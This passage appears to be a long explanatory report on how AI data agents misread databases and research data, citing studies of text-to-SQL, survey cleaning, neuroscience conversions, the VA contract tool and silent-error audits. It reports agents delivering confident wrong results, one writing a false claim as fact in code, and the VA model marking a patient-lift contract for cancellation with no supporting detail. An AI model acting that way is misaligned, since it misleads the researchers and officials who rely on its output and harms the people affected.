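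Always answering is a weak baseline, so Helwig also tried a method that uses much less compute. It asks the model the same question five times, takes the most common result and abstains when too few of the five agree. On Spider, this voting method did about as well as Rosetta. When each answered half of the questions about fully scrambled databases, voting was right on 56 percent and Rosetta on 44 percent. When each answered a quarter, voting was right on 67 percent and Rosetta on 69 percent. Rosetta was better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, but its weaker queries cancelled out that advantage.

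On scrambled BIRD databases, checking whether the model's five answers agreed failed to flag its errors. The model kept writing the same wrong query, so its answers agreed most when they were wrong. Without hints, Rosetta avoided nearly all the errors, but only by leaving most questions unanswered. It answered 21 of 379 questions and got 17 of those wrong, while the model alone got 347 wrong and 32 right.

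That restraint was useful in the simulated hospital database. One question was how many patients had a cough. The correct answer was 87, but Rosetta could not identify which code meant "cough", so its draft query left out the filter and counted all 133 patients. A check detected the missing filter, and Rosetta asked for confirmation instead of reporting 133.

### Reasons for caution about the study

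Removing names from a public benchmark only imitates a neglected company database. Gemini may have seen the original databases in training and recognised some of them by their values. Helwig also tried Rosetta on business databases and reports large improvements, but those databases were synthetic, and Helwig wrote both the data and the questions.

The confidence limits, the most distinctive part of the design, seem to have had little effect. Removing all of them changed the outcome of one question in 41. Checking that the query ran and gave a plausible result provided most of the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. A selector trained on ordinary signals of this kind beat Rosetta's score, but it needs questions with known answers, which an undocumented database does not have.

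Rosetta can also correctly identify what a column contains but mistake its role. In one Spider database, 28 of its 63 answers were wrong, partly because it recognised columns of cities but could not tell which city a question referred to.

Helwig built the system, designed the tests and wrote most of the comparisons, and nobody else has repeated them. An earlier version of the Spider study connected Rosetta to the wrong database, which made its confidence scores look almost useless until Helwig found the fault and ran the study again. A smaller mistake remains in the paper, where the example of a valid card number, 4539567890123410, fails the Luhn check because its sum is 73, which is not a multiple of 10. Helwig is unusually open about faults and failed predictions, which makes the negative findings easier to believe. Khoeurn and colleagues independently confirm that a model does badly when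 it has to guess what coded names mean, but their experiment provides no evidence about Rosetta.

### Learning from past queries

A column's values show what it contains, but not how people use it. At the company described earlier, "current staff" excludes contractors, and examining the personnel table wouldn't reveal that rule. A log of past queries might, because people who knew the rule would have kept adding the same payroll filter.

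The idea of using query logs to interpret a database is older than current language models. *Bridging the Semantic Gap with SQL Query Logs in Natural Language Interfaces* (2019) proposed using them to match words in a question to columns and to work out how to join tables. In *Automatic Metadata Extraction for Text-to-SQL* (2025), Shkapenyuk, Srivastava and colleagues write that in their decades of experience, the hardest part of writing queries has been understanding what the database contains.

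Akgül, Kapahi and Muppidi (2026), in *Schema-Free Text-to-SQL*, built a system of this kind at Amazon from about 500,000 past queries on 240 tables with no documentation. The table names include `f_pto_agg`, while the people asking questions talk about "approved time-off requests". The system works as follows:

1. It counts how often each table appears in the log, and a language model records which columns people used to join the tables.
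2. The model reads sample queries for each table and writes a description of the table and its columns.
3. It lists the business ideas connected with each table, such as "employee" or "time-off".
4. When a question arrives, the system finds tables that share its ideas, follows the usual joins to related tables, and gives the model similar past queries as examples.

Two data engineers compared the new system's queries with those of a simpler system, which chose tables by how closely their descriptions resembled the question. They preferred the new system's queries on 70 percent of questions and the simpler system's on 10 percent. The test had only 35 questions, and a language model had written 25 of them.

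The larger public test, BEAVER, has 209 questions about business and university databases. It is less relevant than it looks because it has no query logs, so the team had to generate the descriptions and joins from its schema files. The new system's queries ran 95.7 percent of the time, compared with 60.8 percent for the simpler system, but a query that runs may still be wrong. On questions with one clear answer, a language model acting as judge preferred the human-written query in 65 percent of cases and the new system's in 26 percent.

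In one failure, the question was about instructors on a mailing list called "keeper-zephyr". The system missed the mailing-list tables and searched for a department with that name, and the query ran without an error.

Query logs help most where documentation is poor. MotherDuck, which sells a database service, reports in *Query-Log-Informed Schema Descriptions and their Impact on Text-to-SQL* that descriptions written from logs improved accuracy by up to 16 percent on a real company database, but by only 2 to 3 percent on BIRD, which already has good documentation. The page summarises Egorova's (2025) thesis work. In one example, a column stores chemical bond types as "=", "#" and "-". A model that has not seen the values used in past queries may search for "double", "triple" or "single" and find nothing.

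Past queries can also pass on mistakes. If an office's analysts have always written `status <> 'closed'`, which drops every case with a blank status, a system that learns from their log will probably do the same. Rosetta's scale allows a confidence of 0.95 once three accepted queries have used a column, which is more than it allows for a document that states the column's meaning. That is reasonable if the people who accepted the results knew what correct results should look like, but a log usually records only that a query ran.

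## AI agents preparing other people's research data

Researchers often analyse data that somebody else collected. They first have to find the right columns, decode the answers, combine files and decide how to handle missing values. Data agents now do some of this work. They usually have readable column names and some documentation, so they start from a much better position than the models in Helwig's tests. Two experiments in 2026 compared agents' work with that of people who had studied the data closely, one using a British survey and the other using recordings from mouse brains.

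### Missing answers in surveys

Surveys often use a separate sentinel value for each reason an answer is missing, such as a refusal or a question that did not apply. British cohort studies, which follow the same people for decades, mostly use negative numbers for these values, though some older files use positive ones.

Other surveys code missing answers differently. The British Election Study's *How are missing/not applicable/don't know responses dealt with?* explains that 9999 means "don't know", and that the team chose such a high number so that any check would reveal it. The University of Auckland's data dictionary for a New Zealand cohort study lists birth weight in grams, with 98 for "refused" and 99 for "don't know". No baby weighs 99 grams, so anyone who looks at the lowest values will notice the codes, though the average may still look ordinary.

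Older models were bad at spotting codes for missing values without help. In *Lost in the Pipeline*, Spreafico, Tassini and colleagues (2025) introduced several kinds of errors into a small table of American property sales and asked models such as GPT-4o to repair it. The models found empty cells but struggled when a missing value appeared as −1 or a dash.

For *Exploring LLM Agents for Cleaning Tabular Machine Learning Datasets*, Bendinelli, Dox and Holz (2025) deleted 70 percent of the 2016 and 2017 entries for Portugal from the country column of a hotel-booking file. Portugal was the most common country in the 2015 bookings, but the LLM agents cleaning the file used this clue in only one run and typically filled the gaps with "Other". They tended to check entries one at a time and rarely compared one year with another. Two data scientists who had an hour to clean each file did not improve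 this one either.

### Twenty tasks from a cohort study

In *Agentic coding without the cloud*, Nixon, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer models more fully at University College London. They used Next Steps, a study that has followed people in England born in 1989–90 from age 14 to 32. Experienced researchers had already written programs that turn the raw survey files into a clean dataset, and a colleague had checked the code. The team divided this work into 20 tasks that produce 102 variables, such as ethnicity, body mass index and household income.

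The models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and small, with 8 to 35 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The team chose them because a researcher can run them on a good desktop computer. Data access agreements often forbid researchers from sending personal data to an outside company, which rules out the largest commercial models.

For each task, a model received the survey files and their data dictionary. The main instructions also specified the logic of the task and the categories the result should have. The model then wrote a program in the statistical language R, ran it and corrected any errors. Each model attempted every task three times.

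The team compared the resulting files cell by cell with the researchers' own. A categorical variable counted as correct if at least 95 percent of its cells matched. A numerical variable had to match exactly, apart from small rounding differences.

| Model | Variables produced | Share of those correct | Share correct, ignoring missing values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.7% | 86.2% | 94.4% |
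| Qwen3.6-35B | 99.3% | 82.2% | 86.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 98.0% | 79.3% | 89.0% |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 97.1% | 76.4% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 98.0% | 75.3% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.7% | 62.9% | 79.8% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 95.4% | 55.1% | 80.5% |

The eighth model, Gemma 4 E4B, produced nothing usable because it could not keep to the format that the agent software required.

Every model in the table produced nearly all the variables, so checking only that the expected columns existed would have shown little difference between the best and worst models. The models did well on variables that mean much the same everywhere, such as sex and body mass index, but badly on those that depend on how this survey asked its questions. In 21 attempts, no model fully completed the housing task, which covers whether people own or rent their homes.

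The last column of the table shows how much of the error came from missing answers. When the team left missing values out of the comparison, the share of Ministral's variables that were wrong fell from 45 to under 20 percent, and Gemma's from 14 to about 6. Missing codes accounted for roughly half or more of the failures for most of the models. The data dictionary had explained the codes, so in most of these cases the models failed to apply a documented convention.

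Some mismatches came down to judgment calls. For ethnicity, Gemma used the category labels from earlier rounds of the survey, while the researchers chose the more general labels from later rounds. The 95 percent rule can also overstate accuracy, because a variable can count as correct with one cell in 20 wrong. Scores dropped steeply when the team required a perfect match.

### How a missing minus sign changed the results

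Ministral's worst documented mistake concerned income at age 32. The researchers' version uses −1 for people to whom the question did not apply, but Ministral's program labelled them "1", an ordinary value. The program ran without a warning and the column looked normal. Nixon and colleagues found the mistake only by comparing the file with the correct one.

Coding "not applicable" as an income can reverse a result. In an invented example, ten people who had no job at 19 all earn £400 a week at 32. Of ten people who did have a job at 19, six earn £450 a week at 32 and the earnings question does not apply to the other four. The correct comparison leaves those four out, and the group that worked early earns £50 more. If a program instead gives the four code 1, and code 1 is an income band with a midpoint of £20, the group's average falls to £278 and it appears to earn £122 less.

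The team ran the same kind of comparison on the real data. The ranges in brackets in the table are 95 percent confidence intervals. If a range includes zero, the data are compatible with no difference.

| Difference in income at 32 | Researchers' data | Ministral's data |
|---|---|---|
| White and Black African people | £54 (−£6 to £114) | £165 (£106 to £224) |
| In paid work at 19 and not | −£39 (−£64 to −£12) | £11 (−£15 to £36) |
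| Men and women | £46 (£25 to £67) | £38 (£17 to £59) |

Ministral's file would have misled a researcher twice. It shows a large ethnic difference in income where the correct data show no clear one, and it hides a real link between work at 19 and income at 32. The comparison of men and women was roughly right, but a researcher could not tell from the file which of the three results to trust.

Ministral also mishandled missing values when it derived people's sex, leaving gaps that the correct data do not have. But it seldom confused men with women, so the difference in body mass index between them changed only from −0.68 to −0.66. How much a mishandled missing code distorts the results depends on whether it becomes another missing value or a plausible answer.

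The data Gemma prepared gave exactly the same results as the researchers' data in all six regressions the team ran, three on income and three on body mass index. This is only limited reassurance, because those regressions used five variables, and Gemma had completed the tasks for all five correctly in every attempt. Nobody tested a finding that depends on housing or on the young people's education, two tasks that Gemma never fully completed. Ministral completed the income task in two of three attempts, so the same model with the same instructions can probably produce a correct file on one attempt and a corrupted one on another.

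### Shorter instructions and unwritten choices

Few researchers would write out the logic of every variable before asking for help, so the team repeated the test with short prompts that named only the variables and their categories. With these prompts, 63.1 percent of the variables the best models produced were correct, compared with 41.8 percent for Ministral.

Missing codes explain only part of this drop. With short prompts, Gemma's score rises to only 76.5 percent when missing values are left out, compared with 94.4 percent under the detailed instructions. Most of the additional failures therefore involved other choices, such as which survey round to prefer when two rounds disagree. The researchers had made those choices, and a model with a short prompt had to guess them. About 87 percent of individual cells still matched the researchers' version, which suggests that many of the failed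 variables were partly right.

Large commercial models have the same difficulty when the documentation is incomplete. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two leading coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, could reproduce 72 figures from a 2014 paper on immigration and support for social policy, which used an international survey. In the survey's 1996 round, the household-income column contains the value 999,996 for people who gave no answer. Neither the 2014 paper nor its supplement explains how the original analysis treated those people, how it classified self-employment for people without a job, or how it handled a few similar decisions.

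The number 999,996 is easy to notice, but there are several defensible ways to treat it. The agents' choices on this and the other undocumented points changed the number of people in the analysis by up to about 1,000. When the agents had only the paper's methods, they got the direction and statistical significance of a figure right about 70 to 80 percent of the time, but they almost never reproduced the exact numbers. Both agents reproduced all the numbers once they also had the paper's analysis program, which needed the missing rules to run and therefore contained them.

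### Eight neuroscience datasets

*Neurodata Without Boredom* (Zhang and Branson, 2026) describes the second large experiment, run at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia. It used eight recent papers with recordings from large numbers of neurons in mice. For each paper, Claude Code and Codex had the text, the raw data and the released code from the start. The agents had to convert the data into one common format so that a simple program, called a decoder, could learn to predict from the brain activity what the mouse was doing or seeing. Each agent tried each dataset three times, for a total of 48 runs.

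Many of the choices in such a conversion have several reasonable answers, so checking the final file is not enough. The researchers wrote their own solution for every dataset and broke the work into 206 decisions, such as which neurons to keep or how to handle a missing measurement. Six runs for each decision gave 1,236 decisions, and two people rated every one on a five-point scale: incorrect, concerning, ok, match (the same as the researchers' solution) or better.

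People who know the field well do not always agree on what counts as a mistake. The first evaluator rated 159 of the decisions, or 13 percent, as incorrect or concerning. The second flagged 154, only 95 of which the first had also flagged. The evaluators agreed on 90 percent of all decisions, mainly because most were plainly acceptable.

Agents made about 26 decisions per run on average. At 87 percent accuracy per decision, only about 3 percent of runs would be free of errors if errors were independent. Errors tend to cluster, so the true figure should be somewhat higher, but Zhang and Branson still found that error-free runs were rare.

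They also applied a cruder test, which checks only whether the finished file has the right format, roughly the right numbers of mice, trials and neurons, and data from which the decoder can learn as well as it did from their own version. Of the 48 runs, 11 passed every check. The test can fail a valid solution that differs from the researchers' own. It can also reward a bad decision. In one run, Claude Code averaged brain activity over periods of 750 milliseconds, which removed most of the fast changes in the signal, yet the decoder predicted four of its five targets better than it did with the researchers' data.

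Very few of the mistakes were programs that crashed. Most belonged to one of these classes:

| Class of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Filtering | Codex used a different rule for choosing neurons in each of three runs, and one rule excluded the primary visual area |
| Time resolution | Claude Code averaged the signal over 750 milliseconds |
| Processing | A camera had skipped some frames, and Claude Code spread the remaining ones evenly, which put them out of step with the brain activity |
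| False assumption about meaning | Claude Code read +1 as "right" when it meant "left" |
| Misleading variable name | Both agents took the side a mouse should have licked for the side it did lick |

The last two classes differ from Ministral's mistake. The cohort study's dictionary gave the meaning of the missing codes, but Ministral's program wrote the wrong number. Somebody could catch that mechanically by counting the people with each code before and after the program ran. The neuroscience agents misunderstood a column and then wrote a program that did what they intended. Counting rows would not reveal the problem, because the number of rows is correct.

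### When +1 means left

One of the datasets came from the International Brain Laboratory, a large consortium. In each trial a mouse could choose left or right, and a column called `choice` records the result as +1 for left, −1 for right and 0 for no response. Most people would guess that +1 means right, as on the horizontal axis of a graph.

Codex found the convention in the consortium's software and labelled the choices correctly in all three runs, while Claude Code reversed the labels in all three. In one run, Claude Code wrote a comment in its program stating as fact that −1 meant left.

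The decoder cannot detect swapped trial labels, because it learns to tell the two kinds of trial apart equally well either way. The swap would matter to a scientist who asked which side of the brain becomes active before a leftward choice, or who combined the file with a correctly labelled one.

Running the agent again would not have helped either, because Claude Code made the same wrong assumption every time. Comparing repeated runs would expose some other errors, since an agent's three attempts received different ratings in more than a fifth of the decisions.

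### A column called R

In another experiment, mice had to lick to the left or to the right, and the agents needed to record which side each mouse had licked. The data contain two columns called `bp.R` and `bp.L`, with a true or false value for each trial. They look like a record of the licks, but they hold the instruction, meaning the side the mouse was supposed to choose. To find the side it did choose, one has to combine the instruction with the columns that record whether the mouse got the trial right:

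| Instructed side | Result | Side the mouse licked | Side according to `bp.R` and `bp.L` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Correct | Right | Right |
| Right | Wrong | Left | Right |
| Left | Correct | Left | Left |
| Left | Wrong | Right | Left |

The misreading gives the right label whenever the mouse performs correctly. If mice succeed in 80 percent of the trials in which they respond, 80 percent of those labels will be right, and someone who checks a handful may see nothing odd. The wrong labels all fall on trials where the mouse made a mistake, which are the only trials that could show whether a neuron follows the instruction or the movement.

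Four of the six runs were incorrect. They used `bp.R` directly, without checking the name against the neighbouring columns. One of the two correct runs combined the columns as in the table, and the other looked up the times of the actual licks.

The decoder's accuracy again gave no warning. In all four incorrect runs, it predicted the supposed lick direction 4 to 7 percent more accurately than it did with the researchers' data. In one of the correct runs it did slightly worse. (The researchers' version had three categories, which may have made their task harder.)

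Sometimes the agents had the right information and failed to use it. In a dataset from the Allen Institute, one microscope records up to eight layers of the brain at once. Each layer has its own "experiment" number, and all the layers from one recording share a "session" number. In all six runs, the agents treated every layer as a separate session, which split up neurons that the microscope had recorded together. Yet in its notes for every run, the agent mentioned the difference between an experiment and a session.

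Zhang and Branson suggest that scientists who share data should include working analysis code, give variables names that match their meaning, and publish totals that others can check their work against. A standard file format did not clearly help. It fixes where a column goes, but the laboratory still chooses the column's name and meaning. Forcing the agents to use the official software for loading the data made no significant difference either.

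### Better prompts and newer models

The agents that produced these results misread `choice` and `bp.R` despite unusually careful instructions. In early tests, agents often guessed what a field meant from its name and skipped basic checks, such as whether the number of trials matched the paper. The researchers therefore wrote a 14-step prompt of about 5,400 words. It required the agent to keep written notes and to resolve any disagreement between the paper, the code and the data before writing the conversion program.

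After seeing where the agents failed, Zhang and Branson revised the prompt and tried newer models, and both changes helped. The best combination, Claude Opus 5 with the revised prompt, averaged 91 percent. These scores are less certain than the human ratings because they came from AI judges that had the researchers' solutions. Part of the improvement came from people filling gaps in the documentation, since the revised prompt also defined several variables more precisely. For example, it listed a category for trials in which the mouse did not lick.

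With the newer models and the revised prompt, 11 of 48 runs passed every check on the finished file, the same number as before. Six of the 11 were on a single dataset. On the dataset with the `bp.R` column, four of the six new runs kept only 12 of the 44 recording sessions, compared with one of the six earlier runs.

In one new run, a consistency check that Claude Code had built into its program stopped the full conversion because two numbers disagreed. The agent found the cause but ended its session without fixing it or delivering any data. The researchers counted the run as a failure on every measure, though a missing file does less harm than one with unnoticed errors.

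### Agents as judges

Checking 1,236 decisions by hand takes experts a lot of time, so Zhang and Branson also tested whether agents could do it. Some agent judges received the researchers' solution along with the work to rate. Others had only the paper, its code and a description of the task, as is normal when converting a new dataset. The table compares each judge with the first human evaluator, who found 159 mistakes and accepted the other 1,077 decisions.

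| Judge | Mistakes found, out of 159 | Good decisions wrongly flagged, out of 1,077 |
|---|---|---|
| Second human evaluator | 95 | 59 |
| Claude, with the researchers' solution | 114 | 219 |
| Codex, with the researchers' solution | 137 | 332 |
| Claude, without it | 45 | 87 |
| Codex, without it | 89 | 234 |

Without the researchers' solution, Claude missed 72 percent of the mistakes and Codex 44 percent. About two thirds of Claude's warnings and nearly three quarters of Codex's were false alarms. A scientist who followed up every warning would waste a lot of time and still end up with a flawed dataset. Having one company's model judge the other's work, a common precaution, did not improve the results.

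These judges, like the one in Google's DS-STAR agent, read the same materials as the agent whose work they rated, so they could easily share its misreadings.

When given the researchers' solution, both judges found more of the mistakes the first evaluator had identified than the second human did, but they often rejected good work because of superficial differences from that solution. The judges are useful for comparing many agents on the same eight datasets, as Zhang and Branson did. They are of little use for a new dataset, because someone would first have to produce a correct solution by converting the data by hand, which would make the agent unnecessary. For new datasets, Zhang and Branson recommend that a person review the agent's work, concentrating on the decisions where agents tend to go wrong.

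## Wrong results that raise no alarm

Unlike Zhang and Branson, most people who use a data agent have no correct solution to compare its work with. They notice a wrong result only if it looks odd or an automatic check flags it.

### The Veterans Affairs contract review

In 2025 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for military veterans, used a language model to help decide which contracts to cancel. The model read documents, not a database, so it had no columns to misread. But it had to fill in fields such as a contract's value, and its mistakes there looked like ordinary data.

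In February 2025 President Trump gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts, of which the VA has about 76,000. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in government or health care, joined the VA review for DOGE, the team behind the Social Security claims. He finished the first version of his program on his second day. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, obtained the code and the list of flagged contracts and showed them to half a dozen experts. The program worked like this:

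1. It took the first 10,000 characters of each document, about 2,500 words, and ignored the rest.
2. A language model extracted ten details, including the supplier and the total value. The instructions told it to write "Not found" if a detail was missing.
3. The model read the same 10,000 characters again and decided whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one the VA could cancel.

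Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* reprints the code from ProPublica. The expression `text[:10000]` keeps only the first 10,000 characters, according to a comment beside it, to stay within the model's limits. Lavingia had to use an older OpenAI model that the VA was already paying for, while other OpenAI models could read more than 50 times as much text.

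The program valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each. Some were worth as little as $35,000, so its figure for those was nearly a thousand times too high. ProPublica found that the model had sometimes read an outdated version of a contract or picked up an unrelated number from the page. The correct values were available in USASpending, a public database.

A contract for $34 million is not unusual, so a person who checked one entry might have accepted it. The error is obvious only in the whole list, where more than a thousand contracts have exactly the same value and total about $37 billion. Counting how often each value occurs would have revealed the error in seconds.

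One contract paid for the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients. The model wrote "Not found" in every field but still marked the contract for cancellation, "assuming the contract is for administrative or related support services". The instructions protected the maintenance of critical medical equipment, but the model had found nothing to suggest that the contract involved equipment. Robodebt and MiDAS had also treated missing information as a reason to act against somebody. A rule that withheld a verdict whenever every field was "Not found" would have kept the model from marking this contract for cancellation.

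Other mistakes depended on facts that no contract contains. The model flagged more than 500 contracts because VA staff could supposedly do the work easily. Lavingia told ProPublica that a hiring freeze prevented the VA from hiring people to do such work.

The program flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Lavingia gave VA employees a list with the "munchable" ones at the top. He said that people reviewed every contract before cancelling it and that VA staff later corrected the wrong values. The VA also described several rounds of review. ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device for cancer research.

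It is hard to tell how much the list influenced those decisions. The VA said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts, but two senators complained that the list it gave them was "riddled with errors and inaccuracies", as ProPublica reported. The human review may not have been thorough either. Before Lavingia arrived, employees who wanted to keep a contract sometimes had only a few hours to respond, and an internal email limited their reasons to 255 characters.

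The program's instructions include three "clarifications based on past analysis errors", and all three deal with contracts that an earlier version had failed to flag. Whoever checked the results was apparently looking for missed savings, and so had less reason to notice a contract that the model had wrongly flagged. According to GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* (2025), the reporters looked beyond the program's output, looking up contracts on public websites and asking people on the ground what the contracts did.

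### An audit of failed runs

*Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) counts how often a data agent's failures are silent. The September 2026 audit covers 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks. KramaBench requires an agent to find the right files in large mixed collections, DA-Code covers data preparation, statistics and machine learning, and DABstep is the payments benchmark in which a blank condition means "every value". The agent was DS-STAR, which already uses a second language model to judge its work. Both the agent and the judge ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

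DS-STAR scored zero on 580 tasks. On 405 of them, or 70 percent, it delivered a wrong result that looked normal. It delivered no result on only 84 tasks.

The team sorted the silent errors into five kinds: wrong scope or selection (using the wrong part of the data), wrong transformation, wrong calculation, wrong output, and fabricated or unsupported data. In one case of wrong transformation, an agent had to put two top-five rankings side by side but merged them without specifying which rows belonged together. The program paired every entry in one list with all five in the other, producing a tidy table with 25 rows instead of 5.

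These counts leave out any task on which the agent earned partial credit, and some of those results may also have contained unnoticed errors.

### One RADAR check, step by step

Yan and colleagues also built a system, RADAR, that checks an agent's work as the agent runs. The agent must submit each operation in a fixed form that names the tables it uses. RADAR records what the agent has seen in each table and how much of the table that covers. Before running an operation, RADAR checks it for conflicts with this record. These checks follow fixed rules, while the language model still interprets the question.

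For example, an agent may need the American sales from a table:

```
SELECT amount FROM sales WHERE country = 'United States'
```

If the table uses "USA", the query returns no rows, and a program that adds up the amounts gets zero. The zero might look suspicious on its own, but if the program then adds Canadian sales to produce a North American total, the total will look normal and include only Canadian sales.

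RADAR can stop this query before it runs. An earlier operation, called Probe, has counted the different values in the `country` column, leaving out blanks, and listed them. If *d* is the number of different values and τ is the longest list RADAR will accept, the list counts as complete only if

0 < *d* ≤ τ, and number of entries = number of different entries = *d*.

Suppose Probe counted two different values and listed "USA" and "Canada". The list is complete because its length matches the count, so a filter for "United States" cannot match any row. RADAR rejects the query and returns the two values, and the agent can change the filter to "USA".

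Now suppose the column has 40 different values but the agent has seen only a preview with "USA" and "Canada". "United States" could be among the other 38, so RADAR lets the query run. If no rows come back, RADAR inspects the column and sends the agent a warning, but leaves the decision to the agent because an empty result is sometimes correct.

A different check catches the faulty ranking table. When an operation would combine two multi-row tables without a rule for pairing their rows, RADAR prompts the agent to supply a rule or confirm that it wants every combination. In the test, the agent then paired the entries by rank.

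### What RADAR improved

With RADAR, silent errors on the 1,054 tasks fell from 405 to 289, and tasks with no result fell from 84 to 24. Accuracy on DABstep rose from 33 to 52 percent, although it fell slightly on the benchmark's easy questions. Silent errors increased when the team removed either of the system's main parts. They rose to 377 without the checks, feedback and repairs, and to 409, slightly more than with DS-STAR, without the initial stage that gathers evidence from the files.

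The improvement was very uneven across the kinds of error:

| Silent errors as a share of delivered results | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 41.8% | 28.1% |
| Wrong transformation | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| Wrong scope or selection | 17.6% | 15.6% |

Transformation errors fell from about 120 tasks to 38, which accounts for most of the overall improvement. Errors of scope or selection fell only from about 171 tasks to 161 and made up more than half of the remaining silent errors.

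This is roughly what one would expect from such checks. A merge that turns 5 rows into 25 is suspicious whatever the data mean, but a query that selects the wrong rows is usually valid and returns a believable number of them. In the earlier example of an agency's open claims, RADAR's check would catch a search for "open" if the stored code were "O". It would not catch a search for "open" that missed the claims marked "new", because "open" would be on the list. Similarly, if some clerks had typed "USA" and others "United States", a filter for either would pass the check and miss part of the sales.

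Hasegawa, Sampat and colleagues (2026), in *Data Analysis in the Wild*, found much the same weakness in a benchmark of government open data. They tested an agent that used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model Google has since superseded. The largest group of its errors, 32.4 percent, came from conditions that the question did not state but the data required. For example, a population table may have separate rows for "male", "female" and "total". If a town has 48,000 male and 52,000 female residents, adding up the whole column gives 200,000 people instead of 100,000. The faulty query has no filter, so checking filter values would not catch the error.

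Only 3.9 percent of the errors came from misreading documentation the agent had received. Many of the datasets had no documentation beyond a general description, so the low figure does not show that documentation is easy for agents to use.

### Why a legal sentinel passes

Checks like RADAR's compare an operation with the contents of the data, but a sentinel value is part of those contents. If 99 means "unknown" in a column of ages, it appears in any complete list of the column's values. A query for the average age has no filter value for RADAR to look up, so it runs unchecked and counts each 99 as a real age.

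The check described above also covers only text columns and ignores blanks, so it would accept `status <> 'closed'`, the filter that silently drops every case with no status.

RADAR records how often each value occurs, which could give the agent a clue. If a table has 400 people aged 99 and three aged 98, a careful model might suspect that 99 is a code. But this is an interpretation, not a conflict that a fixed rule can prove, so someone still has to confirm it in a data dictionary or with the people who keep the data. A rule that rejected unusual peaks would also reject genuine ones, such as the many tax returns that arrive on the last day. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that validation is limited by the available evidence.

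### The same wrong reading five times

Another common precaution is to run an agent several times and trust the result if the runs agree, but this can miss mistakes that the runs share. It works better when mistakes are random, because the runs should then give different wrong answers. In Helwig's tests on scrambled BIRD databases, voting among five answers failed to flag the errors. Claude Code reversed the mice's left and right choices in all three of its runs.

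More detailed evidence comes from a related task, repairing software. *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) tested four models on 50 real bug reports from Python projects, with five attempts at each. The projects' own tests showed whether each fix worked.

| Model | Attempts that produced a fix | Attempts that produced a working fix | Bugs with five fixes, none working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 of 50 |
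| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 of 50 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 of 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 of 50 |

Newer models have superseded all four, so the percentages are out of date and matter less here than the pattern in the last column. GPT-5 always delivered a fix, but on 19 bugs all five of its fixes failed. Gemini produced a fix less often than the others, and its failures were easier to see because it often ran out of steps without producing anything.

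The wrong fixes for a bug were usually variations on one idea. In one case, a program for astronomers was converting a certain kind of data without telling the user, and the correct fix was to remove four lines. In all five of its attempts, Claude kept the conversion and added a warning. Each attempt took 30 to 50 steps, and all of them failed. GPT-5 made the same mistake in about seven steps.

Mehta found these wrong fixes far more alike than fixes for unrelated bugs. That comparison is somewhat weak, because any two attempts to repair the same bug are likely to change the same part of a program. GPT-5's text-similarity score was 0.27 for its repeated failures and 0.29 for its fixes in general. If the two figures use the same measure, similarity would not have helped anyone tell its bad fixes from its good ones.

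A second company's model would help with some of these bugs but not all. For sixteen bugs, only one of the four models produced five failed fixes, but for seven, at least three did. For eight bugs, every model failed on every attempt.

Mehta also told the models to state their understanding of the bug before changing any code. Success rates barely changed, going from 65.2 to 64.8 percent for Claude and from 44.4 to 46.0 percent for GPT-5. Writing down a mistaken interpretation gives a model no new information about whether it is right. The statements might help a person who knows the program, but nobody read them in this test. Telling GPT-5 to write a failing test first didn't raise its success rate either (44.0 percent), although the number of bugs with five failed fixes fell from 19 to 16.

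In another test, Mehta fixed ten of the bugs beforehand, so the right response was to leave the program unchanged. All four models changed it in most attempts.

A software project's tests can show that a fix is wrong, but most databases have no such tests. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) provides some direct evidence on database questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 100 of them three times each, getting 65 right every time, 28 wrong every time, and 7 right only some of the time. It was therefore wrong on 30 percent of the 93 questions with a consistent outcome. The counts do not show whether the three wrong answers to a question were identical.

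### Alarms for sudden changes

Some errors leave visible traces while an agent is working, even if the final answer looks normal. Catching them early helps because later steps build on them. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents long series of related questions about the same data. Accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenth of a series. The later questions were also more complicated, but errors carried over from earlier answers were one of the main causes of failure.

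Khurana's system, ADP-MA, has a monitor that compares the data before and after each step. The monitor uses simple arithmetic rather than a language model, so it takes almost no compute and cannot repeat the model's misreading of the data.

| Change after a step | Warning | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Rows lost | 30% or more | 90% or more |
| Rows gained | 500% or more | none |
| Rise in the share of blanks | 20 percentage points or more | none |

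The monitor helped with a question about the average of an index of magnetic disturbance around the Earth. The data were in three files, each with a year of hourly measurements (8,760). The files had no header row naming the columns. The usual Python command for reading such files treats the first line as a header by default, so it used the first hour's measurements as column names and gave no error message.

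The agent then merged the files using one of these misnamed columns. A merge pairs every row in one file with every row in the other that has the same value in the chosen column. If 100 rows in each file have the same value there, the merge produces 10,000 rows. A trial on 100 rows grew 260-fold, and the share of blanks in the column used for merging rose by 45 percentage points. Both changes exceeded the limits, so the system replanned the step. It supplied the column names itself and matched the measurements by date and time, and the next attempt succeeded.

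Without the alarm, the agent would have calculated an average from a table with far too many rows. An average does not grow with the number of rows, so the answer could easily have looked reasonable.

Khurana chose the limits using 30 practice tasks, and those limits will not suit every task. A correct query for staff who joined this month may drop more than 90 percent of a personnel table. The earlier example shows that the monitor can work, but not how often it catches errors or raises false alarms.

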